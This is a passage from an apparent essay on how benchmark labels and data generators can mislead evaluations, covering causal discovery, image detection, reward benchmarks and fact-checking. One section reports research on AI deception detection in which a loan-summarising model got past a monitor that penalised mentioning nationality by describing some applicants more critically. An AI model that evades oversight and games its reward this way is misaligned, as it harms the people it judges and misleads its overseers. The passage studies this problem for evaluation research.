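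Boulesteix and Eugster accept that neutral studies also have limits. Many use only 10 to 15 data sets, which they consider too few given how much results vary between data sets. Neutral authors may also know less about each method than its inventor. If they use simulated data, they have to write or borrow a generator, and its assumptions may suit one of the methods. MBCdeg's developers, for example, had a direct interest in the result but used a generator that should have favoured a rival.

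### FACTWASH on its author's texts and on other people's

Kwon had the same problem with FACTWASH, the hearsay checker that had looked better than it was on test texts he wrote himself. It is mainly used to check the notes that an AI system stores about a conversation. It looks for words in the original that are missing from a note, such as "not", "if", "might" or "someone said". Its word lists gave these results on the sentences that other people had annotated:

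| Words the tool looks for | Precision (share of flags that are right) | Recall (hit rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Negation ("not") | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Conditions ("if") | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Hedges ("might") | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Attribution ("someone said") | 0.91 | 0.49 |

Kwon had predicted that the lists for negation and conditions would work on unfamiliar text, because English has few ways to express them, and that the lists for hedges and attribution would not. Negation fits the prediction well, but conditions fit it less well because they have about the same recall as hedges and much lower precision.

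The figures are somewhat inflated, because Kwon had taken extra words for the lists from one half of these collections before testing on the other half. Without the extra words, recall was 0.88 for negation, 0.47 for hedges and 0.42 for attribution. So the tool missed more than half of the hedges and attributions in text that had not been used to build the lists.

Kwon also measured how closely he had fitted the tool to texts he could see. He wrote a set of unusual hedges and attributions and added forty terms to catch them, which raised recall on that set from 25% to 92%. On a similar set that he wrote afterwards, recall was 14% (2 of 14 cases). Three rounds of adding words from outside collections raised it to 4 of 14. New cases were enough to expose the problem, even though he had written both sets himself. An optional detector that uses a language model had a similar problem. It scored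 100% when his first instructions to the model quoted phrases from the test set, and 93% without those phrases.

Testing on other people's data also revealed mistakes that had not shown up in tests on Kwon's own texts. On 4,800 sentences from machine-written summaries, the tool at first rejected 65% of those that all three human annotators had judged error-free. Kwon found that it was reading a "not" in one sentence as if it applied to the next, and that one of its lists contained "says" but not "say". Fixing these faults reduced the figure to 37.5%. Some of the remaining rejections reflect a difference in purpose, since a news summary can reasonably leave out "according to the AP", while a stored note should keep it.

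Outside data can have faults too. The tool had a precision of zero on 6,383 sentences from one medical file. Kwon then noticed that the public version of the file had an asterisk in place of every word.

None of these collections can be used to test whether the tool catches harmful notes, because their annotators had marked words or errors in summaries for other purposes. Kwon could not find a large enough public collection of real notes, so he had a model write some from the emails of the energy company Enron and labelled 101 himself, without seeing the tool's output. About 34% of the tool's flags were right, compared with 73% on the notes he had used to set its thresholds. He attributes most of the difference to how rarely business emails contain the kind of hearsay the tool is meant to protect. His labels are also uncertain, since he gave the same label to 28 of the 40 notes he judged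 again.

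## How a generator can give away the label unintentionally

Suppose the person preparing Bristol's tea had filled the milk-first cups slightly higher than the others. Bristol could have sorted all eight by eye, even if she could not taste the difference. The label would still count as secret, because changing Fisher's list would not change her answers. But Fisher could not learn from her perfect score how she would do in a café, where the level of the tea does not depend on the order of pouring.

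The level of the tea is a trace, a feature that correlates with the label in the test but not in the world. The generator's author may not notice it, and a method can rely on it without the method's developer knowing. Unlike an inverse crime, a trace can occur even when the method and the generator use different models.

### Variance in simulated causal graphs

Causal discovery methods take a table of measurements and infer which variables cause which. They output a graph with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. Researchers rarely know the true graph for real data, so they mostly test these methods on simulated data. A program draws a random graph, which serves as the construction label. It then gives each arrow a random weight and computes each variable as the weighted sum of its direct causes plus noise.

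Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that variables further down such a graph tend to have a larger variance. Two variables are enough to see why. Let A cause B with weight w:

A = N_A and B = wA + N_B,

where N_A and N_B are independent noise. Then

Var(B) = w² Var(A) + Var(N_B).

If |w| is greater than 1, B always has a larger variance than A. Benchmarks commonly draw |w| uniformly from 0.5 to 2 and give w a random sign, so |w| exceeds 1 with probability 2/3. A smaller weight is often enough because B also has its own noise. For example, if w = 0.8 and both noise terms have a variance of 1, Var(A) is 1 and Var(B) is 1.64. When the standard deviations of the noise are also drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 2, B has the larger variance more than 93% of the time. In a longer chain, the variance tends to increase from step to step.

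Varsortability measures how strong this pattern is. It is the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, with ties counting as half. Two variables joined by paths of different lengths count once for each length. For example, if A causes B, B causes C, and their variances are 1, 3 and 2, then variance increases from A to B and from A to C but decreases from B to C, so varsortability is 2/3. Sorting the variables by variance gives a correct causal order when varsortability is 1, but variance doesn't help find the order when it is 0.5. In Reisach and colleagues' linear simulations, the average varsortability was above 0.94.

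In real data, variances depend on the units. Recording A in centimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by 10,000 and can reverse the order of the variances without changing what causes what. Using the same unit throughout doesn't solve the problem. Reisach and colleagues give the example of a darts player whose distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both are distances, but the effect may well vary less than the cause.

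To find out how much the trace helped, they wrote a simple baseline called sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance, then uses regression to choose each variable's causes from those earlier in the order. On the raw simulated data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two of the leading methods at the time. The researchers then standardised the data, rescaling every variable to a variance of 1 without changing the graph. After that, the baseline did no better than one using a random order. NOTEARS and one version of GOLEM also did far worse than before. A second version of GOLEM improved but still did not recover the true graph.

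NOTEARS can sort variables by variance without being programmed to, because it looks for a graph with a small squared prediction error. With two variables, that error is smaller for A → B than for B → A exactly when B has the larger variance. For bigger graphs, Reisach and colleagues conjecture that the first steps of the search favour arrows into high-variance variables.

The trace was also useful in non-linear simulations. An even cruder baseline drew an arrow from every variable to every other variable with a higher variance. Its average error on one type of graph was 7.6, compared with 59.5 for a random order, using a measure based on predicting the effects of interventions. But in a real protein-signalling data set, varsortability was only 0.57, and the leading methods showed no consistent advantage.

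### What later benchmarks changed

Standardising removes the differences in variance but not every trace of the causal order. Along a simulated chain, each variable tends to inherit a larger share of its variance from its parent than the previous variable did, so the correlation between neighbours tends to grow. Rescaling doesn't change correlations, so Reisach and colleagues could still use them to guess a chain's direction more often than chance. R²-sortability measures this trace more generally, by testing whether variables that are easy to predict from all the others tend to come late in the causal order.

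Several groups have built new generators to remove both traces. *Standardizing Structural Causal Models* (2024) rescales each variable while the program is generating the data, rather than afterwards. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) adapts a technique for drawing random correlations, and reports less R²-sortability than in two older simulators. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) found that the first generator removed varsortability but left a mild R² pattern in the opposite direction. The second had strong reverse varsortability, which one could presumably exploit by sorting the variables in the opposite order. The 2025 paper's own generator still produced time series with slight R²-sortability.

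Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) add in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that rescaling during generation limits the weights to a narrower range, where some real causal links produce almost no correlation. They write that "Eliminating one artifact installs another" and conjecture that every benchmark will favour some methods over others.

Another option is to measure the trace and publish the baselines. Ferdous and Gani (2026), in *Composable Causality*, did this for their own time-series benchmark after reviewers' questions prompted them to check it. Varsortability among variables measured at the same moment was 0.93. They used F1 to score the arrows that each method found:

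| Method | Raw data | Standardised data |
|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS, the best method on raw data | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sorting by variance | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Random order | 0.79 | 0.79 |

A random order scores as high as 0.79 because most arrows in these graphs run from an earlier moment to a later one, so time already gives their direction. The shortcut can help with only one to three of the four to eight arrows in each graph. Standardising the data leaves DYNOTEARS only 0.03 above a random order and cuts its lead over the best competing method from 0.23 to 0.05. The scores of methods that ignore scale did not change. Ferdous and Gani now supply standardised data and run both baselines by default. *CausalArena* (2026) also lists a random-order baseline beside established methods.

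### An image detector that learned the file format

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (*Explaining AI-Image Detection*, 2026) trained a detector to find AI-generated pictures among product-review photographs. Their 169,751 real photographs came from a service that had saved them as WebP files, but they stored their 16,776 synthetic images as JPEGs. The best model's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.9999, even though no product appeared in both the training and the test images. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.09 on their test set.

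Kuturin and colleagues treated this as a warning. When they converted the synthetic test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. The scores of five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 on the same images. This suggests the conversion had not destroyed the signs of AI generation, although those detectors had done poorly to begin with.

The researchers first tried to fix this by converting the synthetic training images to WebP as well. The retrained model scored 0.9976 on test images that had gone through the same conversion. But it caught only 24.7% of synthetic images in their original format, and its median estimate of the probability that they were synthetic was 0.0004. The hosting service had encoded the real photographs, while the researchers had converted the synthetic ones with their own encoder, so the model had learned to recognise that encoder.

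The second repair put both classes through the same final resizing and encoding. This raised the score on files in their original formats by an average of 0.176 over three training runs per setting, and the best version reached 0.892. Some trace remained, because only the last step was the same for both classes. A classifier using only 44 simple pixel statistics scored 0.7145 on a set where guessing gives 0.254.

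### Labels that record how a text was produced

Texts can carry the same kind of trace. The condition behind one of Chen and colleagues' provenance-inherited labels may also affect the text's length or style. A system can then recover the label without judging what the text says, so even a correct label may be useless for testing a judge.

Chen and colleagues propose a measure called validation power, or VP:

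VP = a_hum − a_imp.

Here a_hum is how well human readers agree with the labels, and a_imp is how well the best of three restricted predictors does. The first uses only length, the second uses surface features such as punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words, and the third predicts which condition produced the text. Both terms are corrected for chance, so 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. If people scored 0.70 and the best restricted predictor scored 0.65, VP would be 0.05, and a language model that agreed with the labels as well as people do might be relying on little more than surface cues.

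Chen and colleagues have not measured a_hum for the sets they examine, so they report only the second half of VP. For pairs of answers, where the task is to pick the one the label prefers, and for single answers, surface predictors did this well:

| Label set | Source of the labels | Pairs, % correct | Pairs, corrected for chance | Single answers, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Role in the pair | 62.4 | 0.249 | 0.303 |
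| RewardBench 2 | Role in the pair | 62.4 | 0.248 | 0.200 |
| RM-Bench | Role in the pair | 54.7 | 0.095 | 0.221 |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 67.4 | 0.348 | 0.300 |
| A set known to have provenance-inherited labels | Role in the pair | 99.6 | 0.993 | 0.993 |

In the last set, the preferred answers all fall within a narrow range of lengths. Labels in the public sets are far harder to predict, but accuracy is still above chance on all of them.

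Chen and colleagues argue that the public sets look sound when a predictor gets one answer at a time but leak the labels when it gets pairs. This contrast comes mostly from comparing percentages with chance-corrected figures. On the same scale, the differences are modest, and RewardBench and RM-Bench leak less with pairs than with single answers. Chen and colleagues' general advice to test labels in the format in which people use them is still sensible.

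RewardBench was designed to prevent systems from scoring well just by preferring longer answers, but this precaution introduced a new clue to the label, because the shorter answer is now right for 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench, which comes closest to chance, deliberately presents each pair in three levels of style.

Language models that write test material also have habits that affect scores. For *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026), a library cataloguing benchmark, models wrote 62,899 documents on assigned subjects and in assigned genres. The name of the subject class appeared in the first 200 words of 19.1% of these documents, compared with 6.1% of passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of human-written books. This was partly because the prompt gave the models the exact names of the narrower topics. Telling one model not to use topic words as labels cut its repetition of them from 82.2% to 4.4%.

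A generator can also favour systems like itself. Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, studied a test of search engines with 51 queries written by people and 31 by language models. The model-written queries were longer, and search systems tended to score higher on them. The researchers estimate that using GPT-4 instead of people to judge relevance raised scores by 0.207 on one scale from 0 to 1 and by 0.069 on another. Systems based on GPT gained a further 0.032 on the second scale, but their extra gain on the first was not statistically significant. The systems' ranking changed less than their scores, though the study used only one collection of queries.

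### Four checks and what they can miss

The easiest check is a baseline that uses only surface features, such as sorting variables by variance or choosing the shorter answer. If this baseline scores well even though it cannot do the real task, a high score is poor evidence of skill. But a baseline detects only the traces that its author thought of. For example, sorting by variance fails on standardised data even when the correlations still reveal part of the causal order.

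A successful baseline also does not prove that the system under study uses the trace. Changing the trace and checking whether the system's answers change is more informative. Kuturin and colleagues put test images through eight encoding histories, and 33% of the images crossed their final detector's threshold under at least one of them. The detector therefore still responded to encoding, even though adding the 44 pixel statistics to its visual features had raised its score by only 0.0009.

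Deleting a trace can damage a case in other ways, so the deletion needs a comparison. Bommarito removed words that matched each document's labels and, in a separate test, the same number of random words. Removing the label words lowered subject-classification scores by about 3.4 points, while removing random words made almost no difference. The ranking of models hardly changed in either test. Bommarito's method can't detect clues that use none of the listed words.

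Another check is to shuffle the labels at random and rerun the baseline, which shows how well it can do by luck or by fitting noise. In Chen and colleagues' tests on pairs, the shuffled scores were at most 0.026 after correction for chance, so the surface patterns in the table are real. But shuffling destroys every link between text and label, including the legitimate ones, so an evaluator can't use it to determine which kind she has found.

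Processing both classes identically, for example by standardising them or giving them the same final encoding, prevents that step from introducing a difference between them, but it does not undo differences from earlier steps. It can also remove useful information, so if a method then scores lower, the evaluator has to work out whether it lost a shortcut or real evidence.

The remaining check is to test on cases from a second generator. Chen and colleagues tried to test surface predictors trained on one label set on another, but only 2 of the 20 ordered pairs of sets had compatible labels. The predictors' scores fell to 0.157 and 0.109 on those pairs, so much of what they had learned was specific to one set. Kugler and colleagues compared two causal discovery methods, FLOP and DirectLiNGAM. FLOP narrows the answer down to a group of graphs, and in this comparison it then picked one at random.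 It beat DirectLiNGAM on a common type of random graph, where that group is usually small, but lost on chains of 50 variables, where the group has 50 members.

But a second generator can share the first one's trace. Kuturin and colleagues used images from ten generators, and they also tested their final method on whole families of generators left out of training, where it scored between 0.919 and 0.979. However, they had stored the output of all ten as JPEGs, so their first model could have passed the same test by recognising the format. Natural cases are a better choice when labels exist. Bommarito found that *SHELF* ranked models much as passages from Project Gutenberg did, with a correlation of 0.870, but that the scores themselves did not carry over to those passages.

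### When a trace is legitimate evidence

Some traces also exist in real cases, and a method that uses them there is not cheating. Kugler and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the 2021 paper on varsortability, ask why researchers work so hard to remove varsortability instead of treating it as an assumption. They cite evidence from Lohse and Wahl (2025) that some real data may be sortable, and point out that causal discovery already relies on untestable assumptions. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* accepts part of this argument. It treats varsortability as an artefact of simulation, but holds that R² reflects causal structure in any system these models can describe.

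Kugler and colleagues are right that a simple clue can be legitimate, but it should be as reliable in the test as in the cases where people will use the method. In the protein data, varsortability was 0.57, so variance was a slightly useful clue at best, and a benchmark with an average varsortability above 0.94 would greatly overstate its value. The same applies to *SHELF*. Human authors also name their subjects, so a realistic benchmark should name them about as often as human authors do, not avoid it entirely.

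Whether a surface feature that predicts the label is a problem also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. MT-Bench's labels are human votes, yet surface features predicted them better than they predicted the labels of any other public set. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have voted partly on length. If so, length is fair evidence of which answer people will choose, but not of which answer is better supported.

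A reliable clue may also stop working once someone has a reason to remove it. Even if most fake review photographs were JPEGs, a forger could save one in another format in a few seconds.

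## The argument that an outside generator leaves the evaluator without true labels

An evaluator can avoid sharing a method's assumptions, or leaving traces of her own in the cases, by using a generator that someone else designed. According to one argument, she then has to give up true labels:

1. The label is a fact about the hidden state of the case.
2. The finished case does not settle that fact.
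3. Only someone who set the hidden state, or who can inspect it, knows what it is.
4. An evaluator who did not design the generator neither set the hidden state nor can inspect it.

Therefore a test with an external generator has no true labels.

Premise 2 is meant to support premise 3, because if the finished case determined the hidden state, anyone could learn that state by studying the case closely enough. The argument fits some tests well, such as the one with 100 AI models from outside companies. If the hidden behaviour appears only after a rare trigger, the evaluator could run the models for weeks without learning which ones have it.

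### What a flag rate leaves open

Suppose a detector flags 45 of these 100 models. If π is the share of models that have the behaviour, then

flag rate = π × hit rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate.

The evaluator observes only the flag rate. The other side of the equation has three unknowns, and very different detectors fit it:

| Detector | Models with the behaviour | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Flag rate | Accuracy |
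|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one in the original example | 50 | 80% | 10% | 45% | 85% |
| A perfect one | 45 | 100% | 0% | 45% | 100% |
| A useless one | 0 | None to catch | 45% | 45% | 55% |
| One that is always wrong | 55 | 0% | 100% | 45% | 0% |

Testing more models from the same source would not help, because a larger sample only makes the estimate of the flag rate more precise. Learning π, the share of models that have the behaviour, would not be enough either. Suppose half the models have the behaviour and the detector flags 45% of all models. It could be flagging 80% of the models with the behaviour and 10% of those without it, but it could also be flagging 45% of each group, which would mean that its flags have nothing to do with the behaviour.

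Epidemiologists use the same equation to estimate how many people have had an infection. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) rearranges it to give the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

π = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

In the original example, this gives (0.45 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.5, which is correct. But the estimator depends on the detector's two error rates, and epidemiologists need labelled cases to measure those. They test people who they already know have antibodies and others who they know do not.

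AI researchers have the same need. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs drawn from different reviews were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers used those rates to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, which assumes the rates were the same for all of them. This assumption can fail badly, as the planet detector showed when it fell to chance level after the negative cases changed.

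The correction can also be very large. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines AI judges that look for faults in conversational agents that handle transactions. If a judge catches about a fifth of the faults and flags 10% of cases, the paper estimates that between 29% and 56% of cases are faulty, depending on the exact rates. The paper offers this only as a rough illustration, because the hit rate came from counting patterns of fault, while the flag rate would count individual turns in a conversation. In one test, the judge flagged nothing, and the paper points out that no correction can recover the true rate from that result.

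### Why inferred labels do not repair the loss

The evaluator could instead use labels that annotators infer from the finished cases. If 70 of the 100 labels are right, a perfect detector will disagree with the other 30 and score 70%. A detector that copies the annotators' inference will score 100%, although it is wrong about 30 models. This is an extreme case of the ranking reversal that shared errors can cause.

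A labelling accuracy of 70% is not unusually low. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested an automatic method for labelling whether an AI system's answers contained hallucinations (unfounded statements). On the paper's own benchmark, the labels were right 74.9% of the time. The paper supplies noisy labels so that researchers can study how they affect training. If someone scored detectors against these labels instead, a perfect detector would get 74.9%.

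Knowing how accurate the labels are narrows the range of possible true performance, but often not by much. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, distinguishes a medical test's true performance from its "apparent" performance, its agreement with an imperfect reference test. In one of his examples, the reference is right 90% of the time and the new test agrees with it 90% of the time. The new test's true accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. It is 100% if the reference is wrong in every case where the two disagree, and 80% if the new test is wrong in all those cases and also repeats all the reference's errors.

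By the same reasoning, if the labels are 70% accurate, a detector that scores 70% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 40% to 100%. A detector that scores 100% must have a true accuracy of exactly 70%.

Obradović applied his method to BinaxNOW, a rapid test for COVID-19. In its manufacturer's study, the test missed 15.4% of the infections detected by PCR, the standard laboratory test. Obradović assumed, based on other research, that PCR catches only 90% of infections and never gives a false positive. Under those assumptions, the rapid test missed between 20% and 23.9% of infections. The error is hard to see because the two tests usually use swabs from the same part of the body. PCR almost never misses the virus in samples prepared by laboratories, but if a patient's swab picked up no virus, both tests are likely to come back negative.

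The *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) from the FDA, the US regulator of medical tests, takes a similar view. A new test will agree poorly with the method it is compared with if the new test is better, but it may also agree poorly because it is bad, and the guidance says there is "no statistical solution" for telling which is true. When there is no accepted reference standard, the FDA therefore wants manufacturers to report "percent agreement" rather than hit rates and false-alarm rates.

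Asking more annotators does not guarantee better labels. Some methods weight or discard annotators according to how well they agree with the others. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) points out that if only one annotator is accurate, such a method would remove that annotator as an outlier.

Inferred labels can still help improve a system. Melo, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Static Analysis via LLM Pseudo-Labeling*, had an AI agent write rules for finding security flaws in code. A second model judged whether each flagged piece of code was really flawed and looked for flaws that the rules had missed, and the system kept the rules that did best by the second model's judgment. The researchers acknowledge that without true labels, nobody can observe how many flaws the rules miss. To measure the rules' quality,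 they scored them against labels that neither model had seen, and the average F1 over eight runs was 0.742.

### Labels that are facts about the output

Premise 1 is false for some tests. Whether a formal proof is valid depends only on the proof, and a program can check it regardless of who wrote it or why. An evaluator can therefore take proofs from any source and still have true labels. The evaluator can likewise check whether a route visits every city on a list, or whether a program returns a particular number.

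But the fact that is easy to check may not be the one the evaluator cares about. Whether code passes its tests is a fact about the output, but OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that the test result can be wrong about whether the code solves the problem.

Other labels are facts about how annotators judge. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) lists as a limitation its method's assumption that experts' annotations reveal the truth. Some questions, such as whether a comment is toxic, may have no single right answer. For those questions, according to the paper, the method estimates the result under the range of judgments that annotators make. An evaluator who wants to know how people would judge the comments can get the labels by asking people.

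She can't do this with labels that depend on what a model believes or wants. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that testing a detector for strategic deception requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that researchers don't yet have enough of these. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Researchers could instead label lies, meaning statements that the model believes are false. The evaluator then doesn't need to know what the model intends, but still needs to know what it believes. Smith and colleagues also found that a prompt meant to make a model lie can change its beliefs, in which case its false answer may be honest.

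### What a finished case can settle

Smith and colleagues' discussion of a model that summarised loan applications illustrates premise 2. Another copy of the model read each summary and decided whether to grant the loan. The training rewarded the model for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may have acquired a habit of criticising certain people with no further purpose. The summaries could be the same either way, so an annotator reading them can't tell which label is right.

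Smith and colleagues compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may understand that it is misleading its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. A single whine doesn't show which is true, but an experimenter could check what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. Researchers can similarly change a language model's prompt and observe how its behaviour depends on what it has been led to believe.

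Whether premise 2 holds therefore depends partly on what the evaluator counts as the case. She may be unable to recover the hidden state from a transcript alone, but if she has the model itself, she can run further experiments on it. Smith and colleagues are cautious about how much such experiments can show, since they think the beliefs and goals of current language models may, in the worst case, be underdetermined. If so, there may be no fact for the label to record, even if the evaluator designed the generator herself.

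In other tests, the finished case contains everything needed to find the answer, but finding it takes a lot of work. For instance, whether a program lets a user's text alter a database command depends on the code. A detector may have to scan thousands of files quickly, while the evaluator can spend an hour on one. She may also know more than the system under study, or be able to look things up. Premise 2 is then false in principle, but the accuracy of the labels depends on the people who do the work.

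### How well experts label finished cases

In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), from Duke University, Amazon and Boston University, measured how well experts do at a difficult labelling task. They asked PhD students to decide whether the scientific literature supported claims in long research reports that AI systems had written by searching and combining many sources.

The conditions favoured accurate labels. The students wrote research questions in areas where they had published as first author, and AI systems wrote reports to answer those questions. Each student then chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking. They also knew that the work contained hidden tests they had to pass to get their full pay.

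The hidden tests were claims whose labels the researchers knew. They made most of them by introducing an error into a real sentence from the reports, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The rest were narrow claims that they had checked against the cited source. About a month after the main work, the students saw how the researchers had made these items and agreed with 99.3% of the labels.

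Working alone, the students labelled 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8%. Comparing this score with a coin toss is misleading because 120 of the claims contained planted errors. If scoring only distinguishes supported from unsupported claims, calling every claim unsupported would have scored 84%.

So the result mostly measures how often the students noticed a planted error. If they accepted all 23 sound claims, they caught 64 of the 120 errors, or 53%. They may be right more often on ordinary claims, because fewer of those are wrong. Of the other claims in the test set, 27% were unsupported, so students who accepted every sound claim and caught 53% of the unsupported ones would label about 87% correctly. This assumes planted errors are as hard to notice as natural ones, which may not be true. Even so, annotators who miss nearly half of all errors are a poor source of labels for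 testing a fact-checker, whose main job is to find errors.

Huang and colleagues could not have learned this by checking how often annotators agreed. In their pilot study, a second annotator from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. To measure the experts' accuracy, they needed some claims whose labels they already knew, and they got most of those by writing the errors themselves.

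### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues responded with a procedure called audit-then-score, which treats the experts' labels as provisional:

1. Experts label the claims and give their reasons.
2. An AI fact-checker labels the same claims. Where it disagrees with the experts, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
3. An auditor compares the two arguments and changes the label if the fact-checker's is stronger.
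4. The evaluator scores the fact-checker against the revised labels.

In the experiment, the students audited their own earlier labels over three rounds, with a stronger fact-checker each time. They did not know how good the fact-checkers were. Label accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* explains that an expert who starts from scratch has to find and interpret all the evidence, whereas an auditor can focus on comparing two arguments.

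Huang and colleagues also give a breakdown of how verdicts changed, and its totals match the first audit round:

| Expert alone | Fact-checker | Expert after the audit | Share of hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% |

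The fact-checker was right about 73% of the time, so the audited labels were better than either the experts' or the fact-checker's alone. The expert usually kept a correct answer when the fact-checker was wrong, but never found the right answer when both had been wrong. One would expect this from a procedure that concentrates on disagreements.

Medical researchers have used a similar procedure, called discrepant resolution, in which a further test settles the cases where a new test and an older one disagree. The FDA advises against using the results to calculate accuracy, even when the further test is a reference standard. The procedure assumes, without checking, that both tests are right whenever they agree.

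Rechecking only the disagreements also tends to raise the new test's score. Suppose a detector matches 70 of 100 labels, and the evaluator tosses a coin for each of the 30 disagreements, changing the label to match the detector if it lands heads. About 15 labels will change, and the detector's score will rise to about 85%, although nobody has learned anything about the cases. The score can't fall however the disagreements are settled, because the labels that already matched stay as they are.

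The same is true of audit-then-score. Every change that the auditor accepts replaces a label with the fact-checker's own verdict, so the fact-checker's score can only rise or stay the same. However, Huang and colleagues have evidence that medical researchers often lacked. The hidden claims include some on which the expert and the fact-checker agreed, and the labels for these claims became much more accurate. Huang and colleagues can't tell from the hidden claims how many shared mistakes remain among the ordinary ones, because most of the hidden claims contain errors that they wrote themselves. Some of the improvement may also come from the students looking at the same claims several times.

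The comparison between fact-checkers is open to further doubt because, in two of the three audit rounds, the students audited versions of DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own fact-checker. On the finished benchmark, DeepFact-Eval scored 83.4% and the best existing system scored 69.1%. The FDA warns that a standard that includes a new test's results will probably be biased in favour of that test. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could gradually fit the benchmark to the habits of the fact-checkers and auditors. They plan to have experts re-audit the benchmark whenever updates have changed more than 5% of the verdicts.

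Huang and colleagues also tested DeepFact-Eval on SciFact, an older benchmark made by other researchers, and it agreed with 84.6% of the labels. They then examined the 29 claims on which it disagreed with the benchmark, but not the 159 on which it agreed, and raised their estimate of its accuracy to 94.7%. The FDA's objection applies directly to this procedure. Some of the benchmark's labels may well be wrong, but examining the disagreements alone could only have raised the estimate.

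It is better to check at least some of the agreements as well, as Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) recommended for medical tests. If an evaluator checks a random 50 of them and finds that 5 are wrong, she can estimate that about 10% of all the agreements are wrong. The FDA adds that the method used to settle the cases must itself be a reference standard. So the evaluator still has the original problem of needing a trustworthy source of labels, at least for a sample of the cases.

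### Learning a hidden state that someone else set

Premise 3 fails if the developer of a generator gives the evaluator the labels along with the cases. Melo and colleagues scored their security rules on 1,230 test programs from a public benchmark, the OWASP Benchmark for Python, whose developers had labelled 452 of them as vulnerable and 778 as safe. The generator was external, but the evaluators still had labels, although they had to trust the benchmark's developers to have got them right.

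Premise 4 is also too strong, because an evaluator can sometimes inspect a hidden state that she did not set. Obradović mentions that researchers often judge tests for Alzheimer's disease by examining the patient's brain after death. The test has to work on a living patient, but the pathologist can look at the brain itself. The evaluator can therefore learn the answer even though nobody designed the disease. In other tests, she can wait for an event or measurement that reveals the answer.

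With AI models, an evaluator may have material that she withholds from the system under study. Smith and colleagues discuss labelling deception from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The evaluator could then give a detector only the answer. They consider these labels sound for current models but doubt that the approach will be a complete solution for future ones.

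Such extra information also matters for measuring how accurate a reference is. Obradović notes that this seems to require a second reference, which would have to be checked against a third, and so on. He suggests that researchers can escape this regress by learning about patients in other ways, such as from autopsies, biopsies or their response to a treatment for the specific illness. Some of these methods are too invasive or come too late for routine use, but researchers can still use them to judge how far to trust a routine reference.

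### When the conflict between external cases and true labels remains

The argument holds for some external tests, but not all. An outside generator leaves the evaluator without true labels when the test case is the evaluator's only source of information about the case's hidden state and does not contain enough information to determine that state.

Suppose the evaluator has 100 transcripts that look exactly alike to her, 60 from deceptive models and 40 from honest ones. With no other information, she has no reason to label any of them differently. The best she can do is call them all deceptive, which gives her 40 wrong labels. She also cannot know which 40 are wrong, or that the split is 60 to 40, without true labels.

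More time or expertise helps the evaluator only if the transcripts differ in a way she missed. If they don't, she needs outside information, such as the author's records, access to the models or a later event.

This version of the argument has no premise about who designed the generator. Someone else who is given the list of labels may know as much as the designer, and the designer may be no better off than a stranger if she loses it. Designing the generator is useful because it usually gives the evaluator information that the finished cases lack, but she can sometimes get that information in other ways.

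## Why the author of a generator may not know the true label either

Whoever writes a generator knows which setting they chose for each case, but the case may not have turned out as intended. If Fisher had written his list in advance and an assistant had then mixed up two cups, Bristol could have identified all eight correctly and still been marked wrong on two.

A construction label is true only if the setting, s, matches the hidden state, y. The fidelity of the labels is the share of cases in which the two match. Some generators guarantee a perfect match. For example, a program that simulates data from a causal graph computes every number from that graph. There is no such guarantee when a language model is told to write an unhappy review, or when a training run is meant to give a model a hidden goal.

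### Course reviews that did not express their labels

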